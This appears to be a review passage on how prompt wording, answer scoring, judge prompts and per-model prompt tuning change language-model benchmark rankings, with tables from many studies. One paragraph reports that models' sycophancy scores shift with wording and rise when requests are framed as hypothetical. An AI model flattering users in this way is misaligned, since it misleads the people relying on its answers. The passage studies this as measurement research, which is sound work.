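Hua and colleagues argue that scoring problems explain much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier researchers reported. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities of the possible answers, which can mark a model wrong even when it would have written the right answer. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact text match on many of their tasks, which can mark a right answer wrong because it is worded differently.

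The MMLU question about glucose, whose correct answer is A, shows how this can happen when software scores answers by their probabilities. The software compares only how likely each of the four letters is to come next. Suppose the template leads a model to begin with a full sentence. Nearly all the probability then goes to words such as "The", and the letters share the rest. If A gets 0.2% and C gets 0.3% (invented figures), the software records C and gives no point, even though the model might have written "The correct answer is A" if allowed to continue. With a template that ends in "Answer:", the same model might put most of its probability on A and earn the point. Models differ in which templates lead them to start with a sentence, so this scoring can create an interaction between model and template even if every model would write the correct answer when allowed to continue.

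To find out how much this matters, Hua and colleagues wrote 12 templates for each benchmark and marked the answers in two ways. The traditional method used answer probabilities for multiple-choice questions and fixed rules for most of the others. In the second method, a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared each response with the correct answer. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

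The table gives the average Spearman's rho between the rankings from different templates. The traditional method covered only the four open models on the multiple-choice benchmarks (the first three rows), so the fair comparison in those rows is between the first two columns of figures.

| Benchmark | Traditional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
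| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA (four models) | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

(For NarrativeQA, the results table gives 0.59 under traditional scoring, while the text gives 0.40.)

The scoring method accounts for nearly all the instability on ARC-Challenge. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% (chance for four options) to 90% across templates when scored by answer probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the judge scored the answers. The judge gave the four open models average scores of 82.6%, 83.5%, 85.9% and 90.3%, with standard deviations of about one point or less, so only the bottom two were close enough to change places easily.

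Stable rankings do not always require a judge model. On MATH, the traditional method used software that detects when two mathematical expressions are equal, and its rankings were just as stable as the judge's. Stability depends on whether the scoring recognises a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it.

GPQA Diamond fits the argument less well. Even with the judge, rho among the four open models was only 0.50. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four lowers rho from 1 to 0.8, so a typical pair of templates disagreed by more than one such swap. Adding the three commercial models raises rho to 0.90, but largely because they widen the range of ability.

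Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, which made 600 answers per benchmark. The human verdicts closely matched the judge's, which is good evidence that the judge was not missing real errors. In this check, 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions had the same result under all 12 templates, but only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions did. On the other 48%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

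Some sensitivity to the prompt therefore remains after the scoring has been fixed, at least on hard questions. This sensitivity does not always affect rankings, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

Experiments with questions about images give stronger evidence that scoring alone doesn't explain the changes in ranking. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven open image-reading models on five benchmarks. They made 48 formats by combining four kinds of label (such as A or 1), four ways to punctuate the label and three ways to separate the options. They also controlled for the order of the options. On one benchmark, changing the format moved a model called LLaVA-OV from second-lowest to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. On two of the other benchmarks, the top model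 stayed the same but lower ranks still changed.

One cause of these reversals was the way models split text into tokens. Failures to follow the answer instructions did not explain them. Some models split "(A)" into the tokens "(A" and ")", so the token "A", which they are supposed to give as the answer, never appears in the prompt. These models often lost accuracy under the formats that caused this problem. Gemma-3 always treats the letter as a separate token, and its accuracy varied least. Better marking of the answers cannot fix the problem, because the format changes what the model reads and which option it picks.

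Hua and colleagues are therefore right that rigid scoring can produce most of the apparent instability, as it did on ARC-Challenge, but we cannot assume the same of every benchmark. The two sets of experiments used different kinds of model, so they do not show how much each cause contributes to instability on an ordinary leaderboard.

### The judge's own prompt

The wording of a judge model's instructions can also affect the ranking. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each of several standard judge prompts. Human reviewers confirmed that the versions had the same meaning. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, then acted as judges.

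The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 across repeated runs of a judge with the same prompt. Across the five versions of a prompt, it averaged 0.40 in the results table, though the text also gives 0.24. Among people given the same reworded instructions, kappa was 0.80.

Inconsistent verdicts need not change a ranking, since errors can average out. To test this, Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) under the five versions. The results differed sharply by task:

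| Task for the judge | Average tau between rankings |
|---|---|
| Quality of everyday dialogue | 1.00 |
| Quality of dialogue on set topics | 0.83 |
| Quality of dialogue with a persona | 0.80 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers on SQuAD v2 | 0.18 |

SQuAD v2 consists of questions about passages of text. A tau of 0.18 means that about 41% of the pairs of models changed order from one version to another, close to the 50% that random rankings would produce. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to last. This may seem to directly contradict Hua and colleagues, who used a judge to make rankings of correct answers more stable.

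The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Hua and colleagues changed the prompts given to the tested models and kept essentially the same judge prompt for each benchmark. Subasic and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the judge's prompt. The judge in the first study only decided whether an answer matched the reference, while the judge in the second rated SQuAD v2 answers for completeness and accuracy from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for interpretation. On yes-or-no tasks, the verdict from the original prompt agreed with the majority of the five prompt versions in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44% on tasks with a longer scale. Part of that difference arises because verdicts are more likely to agree by chance when there are only two options.

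The figure of 0.18 is also uncertain because it is based on only four models and 100 answers per task. If the models answered the SQuAD questions almost equally well, a few changed ratings would have been enough to change their order.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, found much steadier rankings on HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful or otherwise prohibited material. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses of six models using 12 judging prompts that all defined harm the same way. The choice of prompt strongly affected the scores. For example, the share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13% to 37.5%. But tau averaged 0.89, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every prompt.

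The reversals involved models with similar rates. Six of the prompts told the judge to assess a response claim by claim, and under these GLM-5 was always rated less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6, by two to seven points. The other six asked for a verdict on the whole response, and under these the two models were within two points of each other, with the order depending on the prompt. Most of the variation in scores came from requests for copyrighted text, where harm is disputed. The share of responses the judge rated harmful varied by up to 40 points on those requests, but by no more than about five in any other category.

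### What is known about newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small open models released between 2022 and 2025. The leading models follow instructions better, so they should lose fewer points to unreadable answers, which would reduce reordering. But their scores are often close together, so even small effects of wording could reverse their order.

Rosenthal and colleagues also tested two more recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mini and GPT-5.2 nano, with their 48 formats on one image benchmark. Each model's accuracy varied by about four points, but mini's worst score (67.6%) was above nano's best (61.4%), so mini won under every format. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL had closer scores on the same benchmark. The larger averaged 80.5% and the smaller 77.4%, and the smaller won under 7 of the 48 formats. Zhang's six models also included more recent ones, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5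 and GLM-5, but Zhang changed only the judge's prompt.

Tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) have had less attention than tests of ability. A small experiment in mid-2026 varied the prompts in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 26 ways, from typing errors to changes of tone. It covered 14 models of widely different ability, including frontier models. On the sycophancy test, almost every model's score changed more when the wording changed than when the same prompt was repeated. The evidence was weaker on the honesty and persuasion tests.

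The effects followed no consistent pattern across models and tests, and more capable models did not generally have more stable scores. However, presenting a request as hypothetical did increase sycophancy, and the increase was smaller in more capable models. A few weak Llama models accounted for much of that trend. The experiment used only seven original prompts and measured changes in scores, so it does not establish how often a new wording would change which model looks best aligned.

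## Should all models get the same prompt, or each its own best one?

The choice depends on who will use the ranking. A shared prompt shows which model does best when nobody adapts the wording to it, while giving each model its own best prompt shows which does best after a developer has worked on the wording. The two rankings sometimes have different winners, and both can be correct.

### What a tester might want to know

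Suppose a tester has K templates for the same benchmark, and let S(m, t) be the accuracy of model m under template t. The tester first has to choose a target quantity, the number that the test should estimate. The main candidates are:

| Target quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score under one fixed prompt | S(m, t₀) | Which model is best with exactly this prompt? |
| Mean | (1/K) Σₜ S(m, t) | Which is best for people who all word their requests differently? |
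| Low quantile, such as 5% | The lowest score x such that at least 5% of templates score x or less | Which is best for people whose prompts work badly? |
| Maximum | maxₜ S(m, t) | Which is best for a developer who finds the best prompt for each model? |

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the 5% quantile of a model's scores across prompt templates for consumer products, whose users may know little about prompting, and the 95% quantile for what an expert could achieve. A high quantile has an advantage over the maximum because the maximum can only rise as the tester adds templates.

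The choice can affect which models look best. On a set of simple word tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that models based on LLaMA did about as well as models based on Google's T5 when each had its best prompt. But the LLaMA models did worse on average across paraphrases of the prompt, because many of the paraphrases suited them badly. A developer who planned to tune the prompt could have chosen either family, but a company whose customers write their own prompts would have had reason to prefer T5.

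Testers can also combine the results question by question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting a model's average accuracy across paraphrases, along with the share of questions it gets right under every paraphrase and the share it gets right under at least one. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly under each of two wordings, but a different half each time. Its mean and maximum accuracy are both 50%, yet it gets every question right under at least one wording and none right under both. Guessing inflates the "at least one" figure on multiple-choice tests. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently under each of 12 wordings, would get 97% of the questions right at least once.

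### Five prompts on MMLU-Pro

Aali and colleagues, whose comparison of o3 Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared earlier, tested six models on seven benchmarks under five prompting methods. They connected HELM, the Stanford testing package, to DSPy, a library that builds and tunes prompts automatically. The methods were:

- HELM's standard prompt, with no solved examples and no request for reasoning
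- the same instruction in DSPy's layout
- DSPy's layout with a request to reason step by step
- BFRS, which also requests reasoning and searches for a helpful set of solved examples
- MIPROv2, which requests reasoning and searches for examples and instructions together.

The last two are prompt optimisers, programs that try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. They used only training questions.

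Each model's best method raised its average score over the seven benchmarks by 2 to 13 points, with a mean of about 6. Switching from the standard prompt to each model's best one changed the order of the models on five of the seven benchmarks, but only 13 of the 105 pairs of models in the published scores (15 on each benchmark) swapped places. First place changed only on MMLU-Pro and on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. The biggest climb was on GSM8K, where Qwen3 4B, a small open model, went from last to second.

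The MMLU-Pro scores show how the choice of target quantity affects the ranking. With only five prompts, the lowest score has to substitute for a low quantile.

| Model | Standard prompt | Mean of five | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | **77.1%** | 76.9% | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | **78.9%** | **76.3%** | **80.6%** |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 72.5% | 66.1% | 75.4% |
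| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.7% | 64.2% | 56.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 66.1% | 60.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 44.9% | 58.0% | 41.7% | 68.6% |

Claude leads o3 Mini by 2.0 points on the mean of the five prompts and by 2.2 points when each model is scored on its best prompt. The 95% interval for each score is about plus or minus 3 points, so neither lead is enough by itself to show that Claude is better.

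Across the five prompts, o3 Mini leads by 0.8 and 0.7 points on the two without an instruction to reason, and Claude leads by 3.5, 3.6 and 4.5 points on the three with one. This makes sense because o3 Mini is a reasoning model and works through the problem even without the instruction.

The mean therefore also depends on which prompts the tester includes. With only the two prompts that do not request reasoning, o3 Mini would win by about 77.8% to 77.0%. With only the other three, Claude would win by 80.1% to 76.3%. Claude takes the lead once more than about a sixth of the prompts request reasoning. Averaging over prompts makes a ranking less dependent on any single prompt, but someone still has to decide what mix of prompts is reasonable.

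### Why the best score is too high

Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompting method by its score on the test questions, which makes the maximum score too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. A prompt can come first partly because it happened to suit those questions, and it will tend to do worse on new ones.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect when all the prompts are really equally good. If the errors in the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the highest of K scores is too high by an average of

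c × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where c is 1.16 for five prompts and 2.51 for a hundred. The correlation matters because all the prompts face the same questions, and an easy set raises every score without affecting which prompt wins. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the MMLU-Pro results, and an assumed correlation of 0.7, the best of five is about 1 point too high and the best of a hundred about 2 points. A developer who tried a hundred prompts on its own model and five on a rival's would gain a point from luck alone.

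Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect after real prompt searches with 11 open models on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro. Choosing the best prompt and scoring it on the same questions gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method. These figures probably exaggerate the bias, because the reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts and the weights are nearly equal. A prompt that scores 30% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 25%. Much of the gap could therefore be the ordinary difference between a maximum and an average.

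In a cleaner comparison from the same results, the researchers repeatedly chose the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. The average score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both. A difference this small can still change whether a tuned prompt appears to beat the default. In one of the maths searches, an open model called GLM-4 scored 25.5% with its default prompt. The tuned prompt scored 25.7% when it was chosen and scored on the same questions, but 24.8% when the questions were separate.

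The bias seems to come mostly from sampling. In systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found about as much inflation as a simple model of random error predicts. The usual remedy, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains for social scientists, is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another.

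Separate questions correct the score, but the choice of prompt may still be a poor one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top prompt often changed from one set of test conditions to another, especially when the tests were small. In practice, then, a developer cannot count on getting the true maximum. Zhang and colleagues define a more realistic target:

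θ(B) = the expected score, on new questions, of the prompt that a search with budget B returns.

This is the performance a developer should expect after spending B on tuning. It can be lower than the original prompt's score if the search picks a prompt that scored well only by chance.

### Tuning a prompt for every model

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies building products on language models should tune a prompt for each candidate before choosing a model, since they usually tune their prompts anyway. The researchers, from Stanford and the software company SAP, tested five models on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own business tasks. They compared how the models ranked under a shared prompt with how they ranked after an optimiser had rewritten the instructions for each one.

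Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.23, so about 38% of model pairs changed order. Model C fell from first place to last on a task that simulated a consultant answering customers' questions.

The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The consultancy test had only 74 questions. On GSM8K, with 300 questions, the five models started within 4.3 points of each other and each score had a standard error of about two points, so a fresh set of questions could have reordered them without any tuning. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation to see how much the results varied, and they concealed the models' names for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot easily check the work. All 56 examples in the database task served as test questions, although the optimiser had already used 54 of them. The published MMLU scores are mostly copies of the GSM8K scores.

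Some of the gains came from fixing the format of the answers. The GSM8K scoring software took the last number in a response as the answer. In one case Model D correctly calculated that 91 trees were left, but its final sentence ended "after 10 years", so the software recorded 10. The optimiser's new prompt told the model to highlight the final answer at the end. When extracting data from delivery notes, Model B's score rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, partly because it stopped returning empty values.

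*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. The researchers ran up to six optimisers on each of eight models, three times each, using 559 chess puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. Every model started from the same one-sentence instruction.

Before optimisation, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3% of the test puzzles, behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (31.7%) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 (31.9%). With its best optimiser, Flash Lite reached 33.9% and passed both, since no optimiser raised Luna's average score and Muse Spark's best result was 32.7%. Picking the best of six optimisers on the test puzzles inflates Flash Lite's result a little, but four of the six took it past its rivals' starting scores. Its 1.2-point lead over the optimised Muse Spark is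 small enough to be due to chance.

With the original prompt, Flash Lite also cost about a tenth as much per call as either rival. A buyer who looked only at the shared-prompt ranking would have rejected a cheaper model that could do at least as well after tuning. But four of the eight models showed no significant gain with any optimiser, and the weakest models stayed far behind. The improvement on puzzles also did not lead to clearly better moves in short games against a chess program.

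### When one party chooses every prompt

If some models get better prompts than others, the ranking partly reflects who chose the prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested how much this could affect rankings of embedding models. These models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can search for texts with similar meanings or sort texts into groups. Many accept a short instruction describing the task, and developers who submit a model to the main public leaderboard can set its instruction.

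The researchers tried about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets on six small open models. They ranked the models by Borda count, which gives a model points on each dataset according to how many others it beats. When one model got its best prompts and the other five got their worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that ranked last with the default prompts.

This result is possible only if one party chooses the prompts for all the models. On a public leaderboard, each developer sets only its own prompt and has no reason to choose a bad one. A company that tests everyone's models for a paper or product announcement could produce the extreme case, but only by deliberately choosing each rival's worst prompt. A more likely problem is that the company tunes the prompt for its own model and runs the others with their defaults.

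Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also tested that case and found a much smaller effect. The two leading models stayed in the top two places, and the lower ones gained about one place at most in the bootstrap averages, which come from repeatedly resampling the datasets and prompts. In the main text, a model called bge-large rises from fifth to third, but its bootstrap average moved only from 4.05 to 3.90. Most of the instability in the extreme case came from giving the rivals bad prompts.

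Default prompts can also bias scores. The three BGE models use the same default instruction, to represent a sentence for searching relevant passages, even when the task is to classify the sentiment of tweets. On that task and two others, their published scores were near the bottom of the range that other prompts produced.

### Estimating the whole range of scores

Testing 100 prompt templates on all of MMLU's 14,000 or so questions would take 1.4 million answers from each model. Asking only a few questions per template and comparing the raw scores does not work, because some templates would score well by luck. If all 100 templates had a true accuracy of 70% and each was tested on ten questions, about three would have perfect scores.

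PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces the cost by combining information across templates and questions:

1. The tester runs a small share of the possible combinations, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. A statistical model estimates how well each template works (θ) and how hard each question is (β). It gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question with β = 0 and a 27% chance on a harder one with β = 2.
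3. For each template, the software combines the real results with predicted results for the questions that the template did not get.
4. The estimated scores of all the templates, put in order, give the median and the other quantiles.

Because the model accounts for question difficulty, a template does not look bad just because it got hard questions. More elaborate versions also use features of the template's text, so results from one template help predict those of similar ones. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the score quantiles across 100 templates with about as many answers as two ordinary tests. Estimating the median takes fewer answers than estimating the extremes, so a tester who cares about the worst or best prompts has to collect more.

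*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) introduces a later method that uses only the number of questions the model gets right under each template. It fits a flexible curve, a mixture of beta distributions, to the templates' underlying success rates, which separates real differences between templates from luck. Its average error was 46% lower than that of the basic version of PromptEval. With 300 answers on MMLU, the error was 3.7 points instead of 8.5. The version of PromptEval that uses the templates' text was still more accurate on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on MMLU when more answers were available. Neither method removes the winner's curse if a developer picks a prompt by its estimated score and then reports that same estimate.

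The full distribution sometimes shows that the choice of target quantity hardly matters. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first overall under all 100 templates. Within individual subjects, most models' scores still differed by about 10 points between the best and worst templates. On programming tasks, *TREAT* (2025) reports that the vast majority of models kept the same rank under different prompts.

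### Equal prompts or equal effort

A shared prompt takes little work and is easy to repeat, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt. According to Aali and colleagues, HELM's creators also chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that do not need "model-specific incantations". A model that works well only with special wording is less useful to people who don't know that wording, and a shared prompt rightly lowers its score.

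Identical wording can still suit some models better than others. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) acknowledges that the untuned prompts in its collection of tests may favour certain models by accident, but uses them for consistency. In the chess experiment, when Lesort and colleagues gave Flash Lite's best prompt to the seven other models, five of them did worse. A tester who develops a prompt on one model and then uses it for all of them could unintentionally give that model an advantage.

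The alternative is to tune the prompt for each model by the same amount, using the same optimiser and practice questions, and then score it on a separate test. This is fairer to models that need a different style of prompt, but equal effort is hard to define. The same number of attempts costs much more with an expensive model. The best optimiser also differs between models, so the choice of optimiser can favour one model just as the choice of prompt can. Lesort and colleagues ran each optimiser with its recommended settings, without equalising the computing budgets.

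For a company that will tune its prompts, equal effort is still the better basis for choosing a model, provided the tuning budget is close to what the company would use. A public leaderboard has many kinds of user, most of whom will never run an optimiser, so an average over varied prompts is more useful to them. *Measured or Real?* (2026) uses such an average, comparing two models by the mean difference in their accuracy over 16 combinations of instruction wording and option order. A single shared prompt is enough only when one model is far ahead, as Llama-3-70B-Instruct was on MMLU.

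## Is any prompting strategy best across models and tasks?

Researchers who have compared several prompting strategies on several models have not found one that works best for every model and task. Including solved examples in the prompt is often a reasonable default, but a strategy that suits one model can worsen another's performance, and a strategy that uses more computation may gain almost nothing over a plain question. Researchers can rank strategies just as they rank models, but the order might change with the model and the task.

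### How five common strategies work

- Few-shot prompting works because a language model tends to continue the pattern of the text it receives. It follows the solved examples, including the format of their answers, but the examples do not change the model itself.
- A chain-of-thought prompt either contains a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" or shows examples with worked reasoning. Each step joins the text from which the model predicts the next one, so the model can build on intermediate results.
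- Self-consistency runs a chain-of-thought prompt several times, at a temperature high enough for the reasoning to vary, and takes the most common final answer.
- ReAct is a strategy for agents. The model writes a short thought about the current state of the task, calls a tool, reads the result and then writes its next thought, so that each action follows from explicit reasoning about the last result.
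- Reflexion adds self-criticism. After a failed attempt, the model writes down what went wrong, and the software includes that note in the prompt for the next attempt.

Self-consistency takes the majority answer from several attempts, so it can help a model that usually gets a question right and hurt one that usually gets it wrong. Suppose a model makes seven independent attempts at a yes-or-no question. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, voting raises that to 71%. If each has a 40% chance, voting lowers it to 29%.

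### How much depends on the model

*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight prompting strategies on GPT-4o, the small open model Llama-3-8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models had to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use to someone with no technical background. The factorial experiment combined models, strategies and other factors, such as the forecasting method, instead of varying one at a time. Two judge models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, rated the resulting 660 explanations from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

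The researchers reported the size of each effect as omega squared (ω²), which estimates the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for:

ω² = (SS_factor − df × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error).

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall mean. SS_factor is the part of that sum due to differences between the factor's group averages, and df is the number of groups minus one. MS_error is the unexplained variation per degree of freedom. The subtraction removes the differences between groups expected from chance alone. An ω² of 0.06 means the factor accounts for about 6% of the variation.

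The choice of model had an ω² of 0.20 to 0.50, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.04 to 0.14 for the choice of strategy and 0.28 to 0.41 for the interaction between the two. However, these figures do not share a denominator. The interaction figures can be reproduced from the published test statistics if the total excludes the variation due to the average effects of model and strategy. As a share of all the variation, the interaction is roughly 0.15 to 0.22, still more than the average effect of strategy. In this experiment, then, the choice of strategy mattered mainly in ways that differed from model to model.

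The interaction did not change which model was best. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on helpfulness under every strategy it used, though it was also one of the two judges.

Self-consistency had the highest average score, 4.44, followed by a plain zero-shot prompt with 4.35. (These figures are from the results table. The discussion gives 4.21 and 4.12, but the gap is still 0.09.) For self-consistency, the model wrote seven drafts and merged them, because an explanation has no single final answer to vote on. This took about seven times as many tokens as the plain prompt and nearly ten times as long. Telling the model that it was a seasoned data scientist gave an average of 4.32, slightly below the plain prompt. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* similarly reports that expert personas gave six models no consistent gain in accuracy on graduate-level questions.

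Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that chain of thought hurts, because prompts asking the model to think step by step averaged 4.17. The comparison is unfair because that average excludes DeepSeek-R1, which reasons anyway and which they did not test with chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average of the three models (4.66, against 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama-3), so its scores raise the averages of the other strategies. If DeepSeek-R1 also averaged 4.66 with the plain prompt, GPT-4o and Llama-3 averaged about 4.20 with that prompt, almost the same as their 4.17 with chain of thought.

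The judges also ranked all eight strategies side by side, on explanations that must have come from GPT-4o and Llama-3. Asking the model to think step by step came third, the plain prompt fourth, few-shot prompting sixth, and few-shot examples combined with chain of thought seventh.

### Sixteen models write quantum programs

Few-shot prompting did much better in a larger experiment on code. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026) adapted 350 quantum programming exercises and gave them to 16 models under seven prompts. Three prompts were zero-shot, with different system prompts. Another three were few-shot, with one, three or five solved examples, and the last asked for reasoning before the code. Software checked each program by running it in a simulator.

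Prompting with five examples gave the highest average pass rate, 57.8%. Chain of thought averaged 56.3% and the default zero-shot prompt 55.4%. A more detailed zero-shot prompt had the lowest average, 50.8%. A few-shot prompt worked best for 11 of the 16 models, chain of thought for three, and a zero-shot prompt for two.

If all seven prompts were equally good, each would come first by chance for about 2.3 of the 16 models. The three few-shot prompts together would win about seven times, and the single chain-of-thought prompt two or three times. Few-shot prompts therefore won more often than expected by chance, while the chain-of-thought prompt won about as often as expected.

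Cruz-Benito and Faro describe chain of thought as harmful for the other 13 models, but they compare it with each model's best result among the six other prompts, which is a high standard. The last column of this table gives a lower standard, the average of the six, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Chain of thought | Best of the other six | Mean of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
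| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 70.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 75.1% | 71.7% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.4% | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.9% | 78.0% | 74.4% |

Under the milder standard, chain of thought made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's score and lowered GPT-5.5's by less than two points. Each model attempted each exercise once per prompt, and each of these scores has a standard error of about two points, so differences of that size could be due to chance. The loss for Sonnet 4.6 and the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to attribute to chance.

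Together, those two effects reversed the order of the two models. With five examples, Sonnet 4.6 passed 78.0% of the exercises and Gemini at most 70.6%. With chain of thought, Sonnet trailed by almost eight percentage points. Two testers who each used a different one of these prompts would have reached opposite conclusions about which model was better at this kind of programming.

Chain of thought did harm partly because it led models to use names in their code that they had never defined. Across all 16 models, this mistake caused 245 programs to fail under chain of thought, compared with 61 under the five-example prompt. Cruz-Benito and Faro suggest that the models introduced variables in their written reasoning and then used them in the code without defining them there. The 184 extra failures are 3.3% of the 5,600 programs written under each prompt. That is more than the whole 1.5-point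 gap between the two prompts, although some of those programs might have failed anyway.

### How the task changes the order

The choice of strategy can matter more on hard tasks than on easy ones. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which contestants analyse a program to find hidden text. They kept the agent software fixed and compared four strategies: the default prompt, ReAct, Reflexion and a "ledger", which tells the model to keep a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. Of the 88 challenges, 27 came from picoCTF and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection.

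On picoCTF, each model's best strategy solved at most one more challenge than its worst. The differences were larger on NYU-CTF, as this table of solve rates shows. Bold marks each model's best result.

| Model | Default | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | **55.2%** | 50.0% | **55.2%** |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33.9% | **46.6%** | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 27.1% | **45.8%** | 37.3% |
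| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.6% | 31.0% | **36.2%** | 31.6% |

The ledger was joint best for Opus 4.7 but worst for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. ReAct was the best strategy for all three OpenAI models. With about 60 challenges, each rate has a standard error of about six points, so the ledger's lead of three challenges over ReAct for Opus could be luck. ReAct's lead of almost 19 points over the ledger for GPT-5.4 is less likely to be. Benkraouda and colleagues see a difference between model families, but Opus 4.7 was the only Claude model they ran with all four strategies, so the difference may just be between individual models.

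The order of the models was much steadier than the order of the strategies. Opus 4.7 came first and GPT-5 second with all four strategies, and the only change was that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex swapped places with the ledger. But Opus led GPT-5 by 21 points with the ledger and by only three with ReAct.

On logic puzzles, strategies differed little on average, but the average partly concealed larger differences by difficulty. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) tested five prompts on three small open models. Four prompts each told the model to use a particular method, such as making an assumption and looking for contradictions, or building a chain of deductions. The fifth let the model choose its method. The puzzles came from TruthQuest, where the solver works out who is lying, and ZebraLogic, where the solver matches people, pets and other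 attributes to houses.

In the four combinations of model and puzzle set that the researchers tested, the best and worst of the five prompts were only 1 to 4 points apart. The prompt with no set method came first or tied for first in three of the four. The differences may be small partly because the models did not always use the requested method. When the researchers checked samples of the answers, the share that used it ranged from 32% to 99%.

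On ZebraLogic, Microsoft's Phi-4 did better on easy puzzles and worse on hard ones when told to build a chain of deductions. It solved 65.3% of the easy puzzles with that instruction and 58.6% when free to choose its method. On the hard puzzles, it solved 9.4% with the instruction and 15.1% without it. The overall scores, 25.1% with the instruction and 27.3% without it, obscure both the gain on easy puzzles and the size of the drop on hard ones.

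Zhang and colleagues also estimate how much a model could gain by using the right method for each puzzle. At least one of the four method prompts led Phi-4 to the correct answer on 82.9% of the TruthQuest puzzles, compared with 49.0% for its best single prompt. Much of that gap may come from having four attempts, because at the temperature used, 0.6, four attempts with the same prompt would also have solved more puzzles than a single attempt. The researchers did not report that comparison. A majority vote over the four answers, which does not require knowing which one is right, scored 54.9%.

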